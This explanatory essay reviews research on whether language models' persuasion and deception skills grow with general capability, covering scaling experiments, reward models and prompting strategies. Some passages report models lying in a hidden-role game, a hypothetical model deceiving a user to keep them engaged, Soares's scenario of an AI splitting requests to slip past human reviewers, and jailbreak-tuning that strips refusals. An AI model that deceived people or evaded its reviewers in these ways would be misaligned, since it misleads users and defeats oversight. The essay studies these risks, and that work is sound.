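# Do Persuasion and Deception Skills Rise with the General Capability of Language Models?

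## What does it mean to say that these skills rise with general capability?

Large language models are the computer programs that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have measured how well these models change people's opinions, solve puzzles about what somebody else believes, and play games in which lying can help a player win. Larger and newer models have often done better on these tests, and they have also done better at mathematics, programming and much else.

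If models automatically get better at persuasion and deception as they become more capable, a company that builds a better coding assistant also builds one that is better at persuading and deceiving people, even if it doesn't intend to. If the link is weak, a careful developer could keep these skills low in a highly capable model, and a propagandist could raise them in a less capable one.

### How developers make a model, and how researchers size it up

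Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through a network with millions or billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. At each point in a passage, the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the prediction. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". With enough data, training a model to predict tokens enables it to handle a vast range of tasks.

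Post-training is the training that follows pre-training and shapes how the model behaves. Developers train the pre-trained model on instructions paired with good answers. They also have people rate its replies and train it to produce the kind raters prefer. For many recent models, they add training in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. As a result, two products built on the same pre-trained model can behave quite differently.

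General capability means how well a model does across many unrelated tasks. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they use proxies. The crudest is the number of parameters. Effective compute is usually better. It is the amount of calculation used in pre-training, adjusted for efficiency and counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists both figures for the models it tested. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and took about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly five thousand times as much compute.

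For the models with public sizes, all but one of the figures in that list come to six FLOPs per parameter per token of training text. A small model trained on more text can therefore take about as much compute as a larger one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, took nearly as much as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained on only 4 trillion. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the figures are outside estimates, mostly by the research organisation Epoch AI. The GPT-4.5 figure is even less certain. Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 by ten because industry insiders had suggested that ratio.

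Compute also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, relays the finding that capability gains come increasingly from post-training.

General capability can also be measured by what the finished model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cite GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which the accuracy of leading models rose from 54% to 93% between June 2024 and December 2025. Each benchmark covers one kind of work, so a score that combines many benchmarks is a better proxy for general capability. Another measure is the preference score, for which people compare two models' replies to the same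 request and pick the one they prefer. A formula turns the wins and losses into an Elo rating, and the gap between two models' ratings predicts which will win. Elo ratings are an awkward measure of capability for studying persuasion, because a model that is good at pleasing readers may do well in both preference contests and persuasion experiments. The two scores would then agree for reasons that have little to do with mathematics or programming.

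### Persuasion, theory of mind and deceptive skill

El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote a common definition of AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their users". This definition covers both honest argument and trickery. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, points out that there may be no clear line between the two. For example, a persuader who selects only the true facts that help the case falls somewhere between them.

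Researchers measure persuasion with randomized trials, like those used to test drugs. Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them either to a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them, or to a control group that had no such conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points (pp). If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8pp. Researchers can use the same design to measure human persuasion by replacing the model with a campaigner or a campaign video.

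Effects from different studies are hard to compare directly because the studies use different scales. Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale, then reduced the answers to whether each person supports the policy at all, so a move from strong to mild opposition does not change their figures. A 20-point effect in their study and a 10-point effect in the British experiments therefore do not show that one model is twice as persuasive as the other.

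There are cheaper ways to study AI influence than randomized trials with people. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, lists tests of whether a model refuses to influence people, automated conversations with simulated users, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of real chat logs. She still calls randomized trials with people the gold standard, because how persuasive an argument is depends on the listener, their existing views and the length of the conversation. Simulated listeners can show little more than that a text looks persuasive.

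Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know, including when they are wrong. In the false-belief task, the classic test for children, a child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object, and the experimenter asks where the character will look for it. A child who understands that the character didn't see the move will name the original place. Keller and Eisenmann note that children generally reach this point between the ages of four and six. Researchers give language models the same situation as a written story that ends with a question. The famous versions probably appeared in the models' training text, so a model may answer correctly from memory. Careful researchers therefore write new stories.

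Lying requires theory of mind, because a liar must take into account that another person can hold a false belief. Deceptive skill is how well a model can create a false belief in someone else when it tries. An experimenter can measure this skill in people by having one person tell true and false stories and counting how often a listener believes the false ones. Researchers test models in much the same way, or count how often models win games in which some players must hide their role and others must work out who they are.

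A false statement does not by itself demonstrate skill at deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model could make this same statement for three reasons. It may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have the facts but go along with what the user seems to think, because raters rewarded agreement during post-training. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Only the third case involves deception as a means to an end. More capable models should make the first kind of mistake less often, so the number of false statements could fall while deceptive skill rises.

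Skill also differs from deception propensity, which is how often a model deceives in a given situation. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gave 38 models the transcript of a hidden-role game in its sixth round. The model held the secret role, the other players were demanding to know its side, and telling the truth probably meant losing. All 38 models lied at least once, in 2 to 30 trials per model. But the other players' lines were scripted, so the models didn't have to fool anyone. The result is evidence about how readily models lie under pressure, but it doesn't show whether any of them lies well.

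With persuasion, too, a model's ability is distinct from its readiness to use it. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, tests whether a model will try to talk someone into something harmful, such as joining a terrorist group. A model that politely declines would score near zero in a persuasion experiment, whatever its ability. Chen and colleagues checked for refusals in their first experiment and found that the chatbots took up the task in every conversation, so their figures can be read as a measure of skill.

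### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is a correlation: across models, those with more general capability are also better at persuading, at tracking beliefs or at deceiving. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of effective compute across 17 base models. Showing a correlation requires testing a fair number of models that differ widely in capability on the same task under the same conditions, and measuring some proxy for capability separately from the task. A correlation allows a rough prediction about the next model, but it does not explain the pattern. The laboratories with the most computing power also do the most post-training, and either could account for it.

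A stronger claim is that general capability causes the skills. Chen and colleagues make this claim, writing that recent gains in models' general capability "drive a substantial increase in their political persuasiveness". Their experiments assign people to models at random, which gives good evidence about which model persuades more. The experiments can't show why, because the models come from four companies and differ in many ways besides capability. The ranking also counts slightly against the causal claim. xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive model overall, although the paper's introduction presents it as a leap in capability, with about double the score on a broad expert-level exam of an OpenAI model released three months earlier.

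Better evidence would come from varying capability while holding everything else fixed. Hackenburg and colleagues partly did this by giving open models of very different sizes the same post-training on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. A supporter of the causal claim would also have to rule out other explanations for a strong result. One is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, which an instruction to cite more facts can raise without any change in the model. Another is personalization, adapting a message to facts known about the reader. A third is a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of several candidate replies will shift opinion most, so that the system can send that one.

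The strongest claim, the inseparability claim, is that persuasive and deceptive skill come with general capability and that nobody can withhold or remove them without losing that capability. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes this claim about deception in a figure caption, which says it is "impossible to remove it without damaging the model's core intelligence". The same survey ends by asking for AI whose honesty is learnable and verifiable. The two statements are compatible only if honesty means not using a skill that the model still has, so the distinction between skill and propensity is important here.

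The fullest argument comes from Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues that deception can come from general problem-solving rather than a separate part of an AI's reasoning. If misleading the operators would serve the system's goals, that is a fact about the world, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting useful facts. In his example, an AI sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and long instructions are delayed because people review them. Training has suppressed any reasoning about how to get around reviewers, so the AI restates the delays as an abstract search problem, of the kind it already solves in strategy games and network routing. The solution it finds is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen or so small requests first. No single step looks like a plan to deceive. To prevent this,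 the developers would have to train the system not to restate problems in new forms, which Soares calls "crippling".

Soares describes the story as unlikely and overly specific, and he does not say that a non-deceptive AI is impossible in principle. His argument has no data behind it and is hard to test on existing systems. He expects that training a less advanced AI out of deception might well look easy, and he would not count this as much evidence that the training will hold later. Persuasion needs a separate argument. The most plausible one is that persuasion draws on ordinary competence, since a model that knows the facts about a policy and can explain them clearly already has most of what it needs to argue one side.

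The inseparability claim is that the skill cannot be separated from general capability, so one clean counterexample would refute its general form. Researchers would have to produce a model that has lost the skill, or never acquired it, and still matches its unaltered counterpart on unrelated tasks. They would also have to show that the model lacks the skill and is not just unwilling to use it. Training a model to refuse lowers its willingness, and *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* reports that attackers can bypass such safeguards through jailbreak-tuning, which is further training that removes the refusals. Failed attempts to remove the skill would support the claim only for the methods tried. Raising the skill in a weak model, for instance with a reward model, would not refute the claim. It would show that general capability is not the only thing that affects the skill,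 but it would not show whether a strong model can lack it.

Some people have expected AI's persuasion skills to advance faster than its general capability. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* page and in Lee (2023), *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, for Fox News). Altman gave no reasons in the post. One possible reason is that developers can train directly for persuasion, because a persuasive conversation takes minutes and the listener's answer shows immediately whether it worked. Plans that take months to carry out provide slower and scarcer feedback.

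Altman's forecast is about when each ability passes the human level, so it is compatible with a strong correlation. Both could rise together, with persuasion needing less capability to pass that level. But the forecast fits poorly with the idea that persuasive skill is just general intelligence applied to an audience. Its claim about persuasion now has support from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including world championship debaters, though the experiments tested only typed conversation. Whether persuasion passed the human level "well before" general intelligence depends on the measure of general intelligence, which Altman's post did not specify.

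## Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early test of whether models become more persuasive as they improve. People rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. Anthropic compared five of its own Claude models, some small and cheap, others large. In both groups, each generation shifted opinions more than the one before. Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model at the time, did about as well as human writers. But the generations differ in more than size, and Anthropic has not disclosed how large the models are, so the comparison couldn't show whether size itself made the difference.

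That spring, a team based mainly at Oxford ran a much larger experiment. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) compared 24 models that differed greatly in size but were otherwise trained as similarly as possible.

### Twenty-four models and 720 messages

Of the 24 models, 22 were open, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters and came from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar designs and training text, so comparing models within a family comes close to varying size alone. The other two models were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the leading commercial models of the time.

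The team gave all 22 open models the same short post-training on 10,000 examples. They first checked whether this was enough in a pilot with 2,325 people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three different sets of examples and compared the results with the version that Meta, its developer, had post-trained. The four versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

Each model then wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, for a total of 720. The positions included requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes), letting terminally ill patients choose assisted suicide, and abolishing the electoral college. For comparison, the team used ten human-written messages, one per position, that had proved persuasive in earlier research.

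The team recruited 25,982 US adults online in April and May 2024 and assigned each person one of the ten positions at random. It then gave 75% of them an AI message, 5% a human message and the remaining 20%, the control group, no message. Everyone answered four questions about the position, and their answers produced a score from 0 to 100.

The computer divided the people who read AI messages equally among four classes of model size, and then among the models in each class. Fourteen models with 7 billion parameters or fewer shared one class, so only about 350 people read messages from each, compared with about 2,400 for each of the two commercial models.

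### The fitted curve

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the persuasive effects in two steps. First, they compared the scores of each message's readers with those of the control group, adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge to reduce noise. These estimates were rough, since a typical message from a small model had only about a dozen readers. They then combined all 720 estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis, a method normally used to pool separate trials, which gives more weight to precise estimates and allows the true effect to vary across messages, models and issues. As part of the meta-analysis, they fitted a straight line relating persuasive effect to the natural logarithm of the model's number of parameters.

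Larger models were reliably more persuasive. The average effect was 5.77pp (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48), and the effect rose by 1.26pp (0.65 to 1.87) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size.

The 1.26pp figure is for a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of model size, which means multiplying the size by about 2.72. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so a model with ten times the parameters should be 2.3 × 1.26, or about 2.9pp, more persuasive.

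According to the line, a model with 70 billion parameters would move readers 2.9pp further than one with 7 billion, and a model with 700 billion would move them another 2.9pp. The first gain takes 63 billion more parameters and the second takes 630 billion, so each added parameter contributes a tenth as much, on average, the second time. The same is true of each added unit of compute if the amount of training text stays fixed.

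Under a logarithmic scaling law, each added parameter increases persuasiveness by less than the one before, but each tenfold increase in model size adds the same amount. If developers kept making models ten times larger at regular intervals, the law would predict a steady rise in persuasiveness with no end. The logarithmic fit alone isn't enough to tell whether persuasiveness will eventually level off.

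Hackenburg and colleagues assign the 5.77pp average to a model of 37.9 billion parameters, the average size in their sample. That looks like the plain average of the parameter counts, which the few largest models raise. A line fitted to logarithms normally centres on the average logarithm, which would correspond to a much smaller model because the sample includes so many small ones. This would change the level of the line but not the differences between models, which the example above uses.

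The mismatch may also explain why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists higher figures for the same experiment, about 9 percentage points for AI messages and 8 for human ones. Half of the people who read AI messages saw ones from the four largest models.

The meta-analysis also found that persuasiveness depended on more than model size. After accounting for size, the spread in effects was 3.4pp between messages from the same model, compared with 1.0pp between models.

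### Does the curve flatten at the top?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the leading models of 2024 were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Part of their evidence is that neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and can run on a good home computer. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by humans.

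These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. With about 350 readers for Qwen1.5-7B, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of two or three points. The fitted line also predicts that the commercial models would outperform a 7-billion-parameter model by about 4.7pp, which is most of the average effect, if they had 300 billion parameters as the team assumed.

The shape of the curve is better evidence for a ceiling. The team fitted several other curves to the participants' scores, including a power law, which keeps rising, and a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. The log-logistic curve fitted best on AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complicated curves. It beat the logarithmic line by about 9 points, a fairly clear win by common rules of thumb. On BIC, which penalises complexity more heavily, the gap was only about 1.5. When the team predicted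 each model's result from the others, the average errors were almost the same, 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the line.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. The log-logistic curve predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would gain only 1.25pp. With a power law, the team calculated, the gain could be as much as 5pp. Extending the logarithmic line from the main analysis gives about 5.8pp at 30 trillion, though the team fitted the competing curves by a different method, so these figures are not exactly comparable. A difference of 1pp or 5pp could decide a close election, and the data for models that existed in 2024 only modestly favour the lower forecast.

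The flat top of the curve also depends on two models whose sizes their companies had not disclosed. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters as a cautious lower bound, though unconfirmed reports suggested about 1.7 trillion. Larger sizes would strengthen their case for a flat top, because the models would have needed many more parameters to achieve the same persuasive effect. When they assumed 1.7 trillion, the S-shaped curves fit the data better than the other curves by a wider margin.

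A harder problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic had post-trained these two models in their own undisclosed ways. If that training made the models less persuasive, the curve would look flatter than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is unlikely. Neither model refused to write any of the messages, and the team argues that persuasion is so close to creative writing and argument that training against it could easily make a model worse in general. The experiment did not test this argument, which is a mild version of the inseparability claim.

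The main result, that larger models write more persuasive messages, held when the team allowed for differences between model families and when they dropped the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages readers often recognised as machine-written. A model's number of parameters predicted persuasiveness much better than the number of tokens in its training text did.

Other research adds little on this point. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three groups of models (GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the GPT-4 models, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7) and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. But each group had only three to five results, too few to detect a moderate difference.

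### Why the small models did worse

Next, Hackenburg and colleagues looked for what the larger models were doing better. They measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and share of moral and emotional words. They also scored its task completion from 0 to 3, with one point for each basic requirement it met: being in mostly correct English, addressing the assigned issue, and arguing for the assigned side.

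Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 97% of their judgements, and a third researcher settled the rest. GPT-4 agreed with the final human scores 96% of the time, so the team used it to score the whole set. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, on whether a message argued for the correct side.

Of these features, only task completion predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average score of 2 or less had no estimated persuasive effect, and the effect rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and the two commercial models had perfect scores.

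The team then added task completion to the meta-analysis to test whether larger models still had an advantage over smaller ones that were equally good at writing a readable, on-topic message for the assigned side. The effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant, while task completion still predicted persuasiveness.

Suppose, for example, that any competent 200-word argument moves readers by 8 percentage points (pp), and a garbled or off-topic one doesn't move them at all. A large model that writes a competent argument every time would average 8pp, while a tiny model that manages it half the time would average 4pp. The larger model would look twice as persuasive, even though its competent arguments are no more persuasive than the tiny model's.

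If this explanation is right, small models were less persuasive only because they wrote badly. Persuasion would then depend on general capability, since following instructions and writing coherent English are general skills, but only up to a fairly low level. Once a model can reliably write a decent short essay, further improvements in mathematics or programming, for example, would not make its messages more persuasive. Keeping a model modest in size would not prevent it from writing persuasively, because a 7-billion-parameter model with a little ordinary post-training already reaches roughly human level at this task.

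A news article from Bocconi University, where one of the researchers works, attributed the largest models' advantage to legible, on-target writing as if this were settled. Hackenburg and colleagues are more cautious, because they had not planned this analysis in advance and could not randomly assign task-completion scores to models. Models with high scores may also share some unmeasured quality that makes their messages more persuasive.

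The score is also very crude. It separates usable messages from unusable ones, but a dull essay and a brilliant one both get 3 out of 3. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus got perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure, but a more persuasive 200-word message may still be possible.

The journal version makes weaker claims than the preprint. The preprint's title included "log scaling law", which the journal title replaced with "diminishing returns", a better fit because the paper's best-fitting curve is not logarithmic. In the preprint's abstract, task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage, but in the journal abstract it is a "potential mediator", meaning a possible step between size and persuasion.

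### What a single message can't show

The strongest models in the experiment date from early 2024, and developers have since changed both the size of their models and how they train them. Each participant read one message, chosen without any information about them, and gave an opinion immediately afterwards. The sample leaned liberal, Democratic and female, which could affect the size of the effects but probably not the shape of the curve.

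The team had also not trained any of the models to persuade. Their estimated ceiling of about 12 percentage points could be higher for models with such training, and they suggested that larger models might have persuasive abilities that can't be shown in 200 words. In a short message, a writer can't respond to the reader's objections or find out what is bothering them.

In their later British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used single messages mainly as a comparison for conversations with a model, which most participants had. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1pp and one by GPT-4.5 by 6.9pp, although GPT-4.5 probably took more than five times as much compute. That small gap is consistent with a flattening curve, though the two figures come from separate experiments. In the conversations, the persuasive effect rose by about 1.6pp with each tenfold increase in compute.

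## In conversation, does scale matter more than training and prompting?

The figure of 1.6pp for each tenfold increase in compute comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. They posted the results as a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published them that December. Besides scale, the team varied the models' post-training, instructions and information about the listener.

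### How the experiments worked

The team recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and tested 19 models on 707 political positions. They took ten of the positions from opinion polls, choosing ones with moderate support so that opinions had room to change. They built the rest from polling topics and from positions that GPT-4o drafted on 15 areas of British politics, half leaning liberal and half conservative. They then removed unclear or irrelevant positions by hand.

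Each participant rated the position before and after, and explained their view in a text box. Those who talked with a persuading model could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group also answered the same questions twice, so comparing the groups would cancel out any change in ratings caused by the repetition.

Two early checks supported the design. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94pp further than a 200-word message by the same model, and the gap for GPT-4.5 was 3.60pp. When the team contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. If participants had only been polite to the experimenters, they would probably have gone back to their old answers.

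Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and there were some signs that the rate differed between groups. The main results held when the team assumed that none of these people had changed their minds.

### What ten times the compute adds

To estimate the effect of scale, the team compared each model's conversations with the control group, leaving out models with extra training in persuasion. They then fitted a straight line relating the models' persuasive effects to the base-10 logarithm of their effective compute. A flexible curve was not reliably better than the line at predicting models left out of the fit.

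Across all the models, persuasion rises by an estimated 1.59 percentage points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) for each tenfold increase in compute. A curve that levels off fitted the single-message data slightly better than a straight line did, but it had no such advantage on the conversation data. With only 17 base models, though, the team could have detected only a fairly sharp bend.

The overall line combines models that developers such as OpenAI and xAI post-trained in their own ways with the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained identically. Differences in post-training can make scale look more important than it is if the largest companies also do this training best, or less important if a company trained its largest model to be cautious or brief. Comparing only the open models largely avoids both problems, so it is the cleaner test of scale.

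In that comparison, each tenfold increase in compute added 1.83pp (1.42 to 2.25), or about 6.8pp over the roughly 5,000-fold increase from the smallest Qwen model to Llama 3 405B. The open models came from two families, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, so they still differed in pre-training text and design.

Among the models that developers had post-trained, the slope was only 0.32pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval runs from a clear loss to a gain as large as the one among the open models, and the post-trained models covered a narrower range of compute, so the result does not show that scale stops mattering in commercial models. The difference between the two slopes was barely statistically significant, and the team had planned only the overall analysis in advance.

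xAI's Grok 3 illustrates how post-training can hide the effect of scale. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, so the overall trend predicts that it would move opinion about 1.7pp more. Grok 3 moved opinion by 9.05pp, barely more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.62pp) and well below the March 2025 version (11.76pp).

### Two versions of GPT-4o

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o have the same estimated compute, but the newer one was 3.50 percentage points more persuasive in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training.

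Dividing the gap of 3.50 by the overall line's slope of 1.59 per tenfold increase in compute gives about 2.2 tenfold increases. OpenAI would therefore have needed roughly 160 times (10^2.2) GPT-4o's compute to get the same gain from scale alone. That is about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, some 13 times the estimate for Grok 3, the largest model in the experiments.

The 160-fold figure is rough because a small change in the slope changes it a lot. The ends of the slope's interval give about 44-fold and about 1,900-fold, and the slope for the open models gives about 80-fold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, says in *How do AI models persuade?* that the gap is larger than the predicted gain from a 100-fold increase.

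The cause of the gap is also uncertain. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either version, so the team inferred that post-training made the difference because nothing else seems to have changed. The team also compared the versions on compute, not on benchmark scores. If the update also made GPT-4o better at unrelated tasks such as mathematics and programming, persuasion and general capability rose together, and pre-training compute would not reflect that. The gap is therefore good evidence that scale isn't the only thing that matters, but weaker evidence that persuasion can rise without general capability.

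### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment, the team tried to produce this kind of gain on purpose. They ran two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, in four versions each: with a reward model, with supervised fine-tuning, with both, and with neither.

The team built the reward model from 56,283 conversations in the first experiment. In each one, GPT-4o had tried to persuade a person of a position, which the person rated before and after. The team fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on these records, training it further to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would turn out to be from only the part up to a certain point.

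They then used the reward model in new conversations. At every turn, the persuading model (Llama 3.1 8B, for example) wrote at least 12 possible replies to the participant's last message. The reward model scored them all, and the system sent the participant only the one with the highest score. This process did not change Llama's own parameters.

On average, this post-training made the two open models 2.32pp more persuasive. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose by about half, from about 6pp to about 9pp, in line with the headline figure of up to 51% from post-training. It then matched or slightly exceeded the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

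The gain from choosing the best of 12 replies depends on how much the replies differ in persuasiveness. If persuasiveness followed a bell curve and the reward model ranked the replies perfectly, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. A model whose replies varied twice as much would gain twice as much. A lightly trained model probably writes some strong replies and many weak ones, so discarding the weak ones helps a lot.

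Results for the commercial models fit this explanation. For these models, the reward model made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08pp) and added 0.80pp in the third, where it chose from 20 replies instead of 12. The combined estimate is 0.63pp. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that extensive post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

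The team think their method understates what a reward model can do, because it compared only replies written under the same instructions. An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop, but this system also needed a large model, a fine-tuned GPT-4o, to score a dozen replies at every turn. The experiment doesn't show whether a small reward model would choose replies equally well.

The team used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to imitate the persuader in 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26pp, too little to distinguish from chance, and did not make the reward model more effective. The University of Oxford's press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, credits both methods with gains of up to 51%, but only the reward model produced a reliable gain.

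Hackenburg and colleagues don't explain why imitation failed. One possibility is that some conversations succeed because the listener is easy to persuade, so a model trained only on successes copies the persuader's habits whether or not they helped. The reward model was trained on both good and poor outcomes, so it could learn to tell good replies from bad ones.

### Eight sets of instructions

A far cheaper way to change a model's persuasiveness is to change its prompt, the written instructions it receives before the conversation. In all three experiments, the computer randomly gave the model one of eight prompts. The basic one only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The others described a strategy:

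- **Information:** present a lot of facts and evidence.
- **Storytelling:** use personal experiences and narratives.
- **Moral reframing:** connect the position to the listener's own moral values.
- **Deep canvassing:** draw out and listen to the person's views before making any argument.
- **Norms:** show that other people, especially similar ones, agree.
- **Debate:** use techniques from debates in the British Parliament.
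- **Mega:** choose freely among all of these strategies.

The information prompt moved opinion the most, by 10.60 percentage points. That was 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which simply told the model to be persuasive. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.37 points. The moral reframing and deep canvassing prompts did significantly worse than the basic prompt.

The slope from the overall line allows a comparison between these changes and increases in compute:

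| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | Increase in compute with the same predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50pp | about 160-fold |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32pp | about 29-fold |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29pp | about 28-fold |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63pp | about 2.5-fold |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | 0.26pp (not reliable) | none |

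Personalization added only 0.43pp on average.

Whether training and prompting matter more than scale depends on the size of the increase in compute. The largest model in the experiments took about 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest, and the overall line rises by about 7.6pp over that range, more than the gain from any single change in the table. A tenfold increase from the 2025 frontier would add 1.59pp, and a 100-fold increase about 3.2pp. A developer who already has a leading model can therefore expect more from better post-training or a better prompt than from the next tenfold increase in compute, but someone starting with a half-billion-parameter model would gain a great deal from a larger one.

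### Facts per conversation

To find out why the information prompt worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density. They used GPT-4o, which found 466,769 fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

The information prompt led to the most claims. With that prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38).

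The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be anywhere from negligible to nearly perfect. There were only eight prompts, and each prompt's estimated effect has its own error, so it is hard to tell how closely the prompts follow the line. The average rise in persuasion per claim is better established.

The team also estimated that the number of claims could account for 44% of the differences in persuasion between all their experimental conditions, and 75% among the models that developers had post-trained. News coverage rounded the first figure up to roughly half, as in Beckwith's *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, a release from the publisher of *Science*. These percentages cover differences between conditions, such as one model or prompt and another. They leave out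 differences between individual people, some of whom change their views a lot and others not at all under the same condition.

The number of claims explains some of the gains much better than others. For the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30pp each, those claims would account for only about 0.35pp of the 2.32pp gain. The reward model probably also selected clearer replies, or claims that suited the conversation better.

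It is also uncertain whether the facts themselves cause the effect. Prompts were assigned at random, so the information prompt did make models more persuasive, but a prompt that asks for facts may also change a reply's length, structure and tone. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) separated some of these factors. American adults discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4, which argued against it. GPT-4 reduced belief much less when told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or presenting the exchange as a debate, made little difference.

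Halving the length of the replies did not clearly weaken the effect either. Shorter replies should contain fewer claims, so this result fits poorly with the idea that the number of claims is what matters. However, the group with short replies had only 137 people, and the team planned its group sizes to detect a loss of half the effect, so it could have missed a smaller loss. Conspiracy theories are also an unusual subject because evidence can contradict them directly, whereas opinions on taxes or immigration depend partly on values.

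*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists three ways that making a large number of claims could help. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The paper has no data that could distinguish between these explanations.

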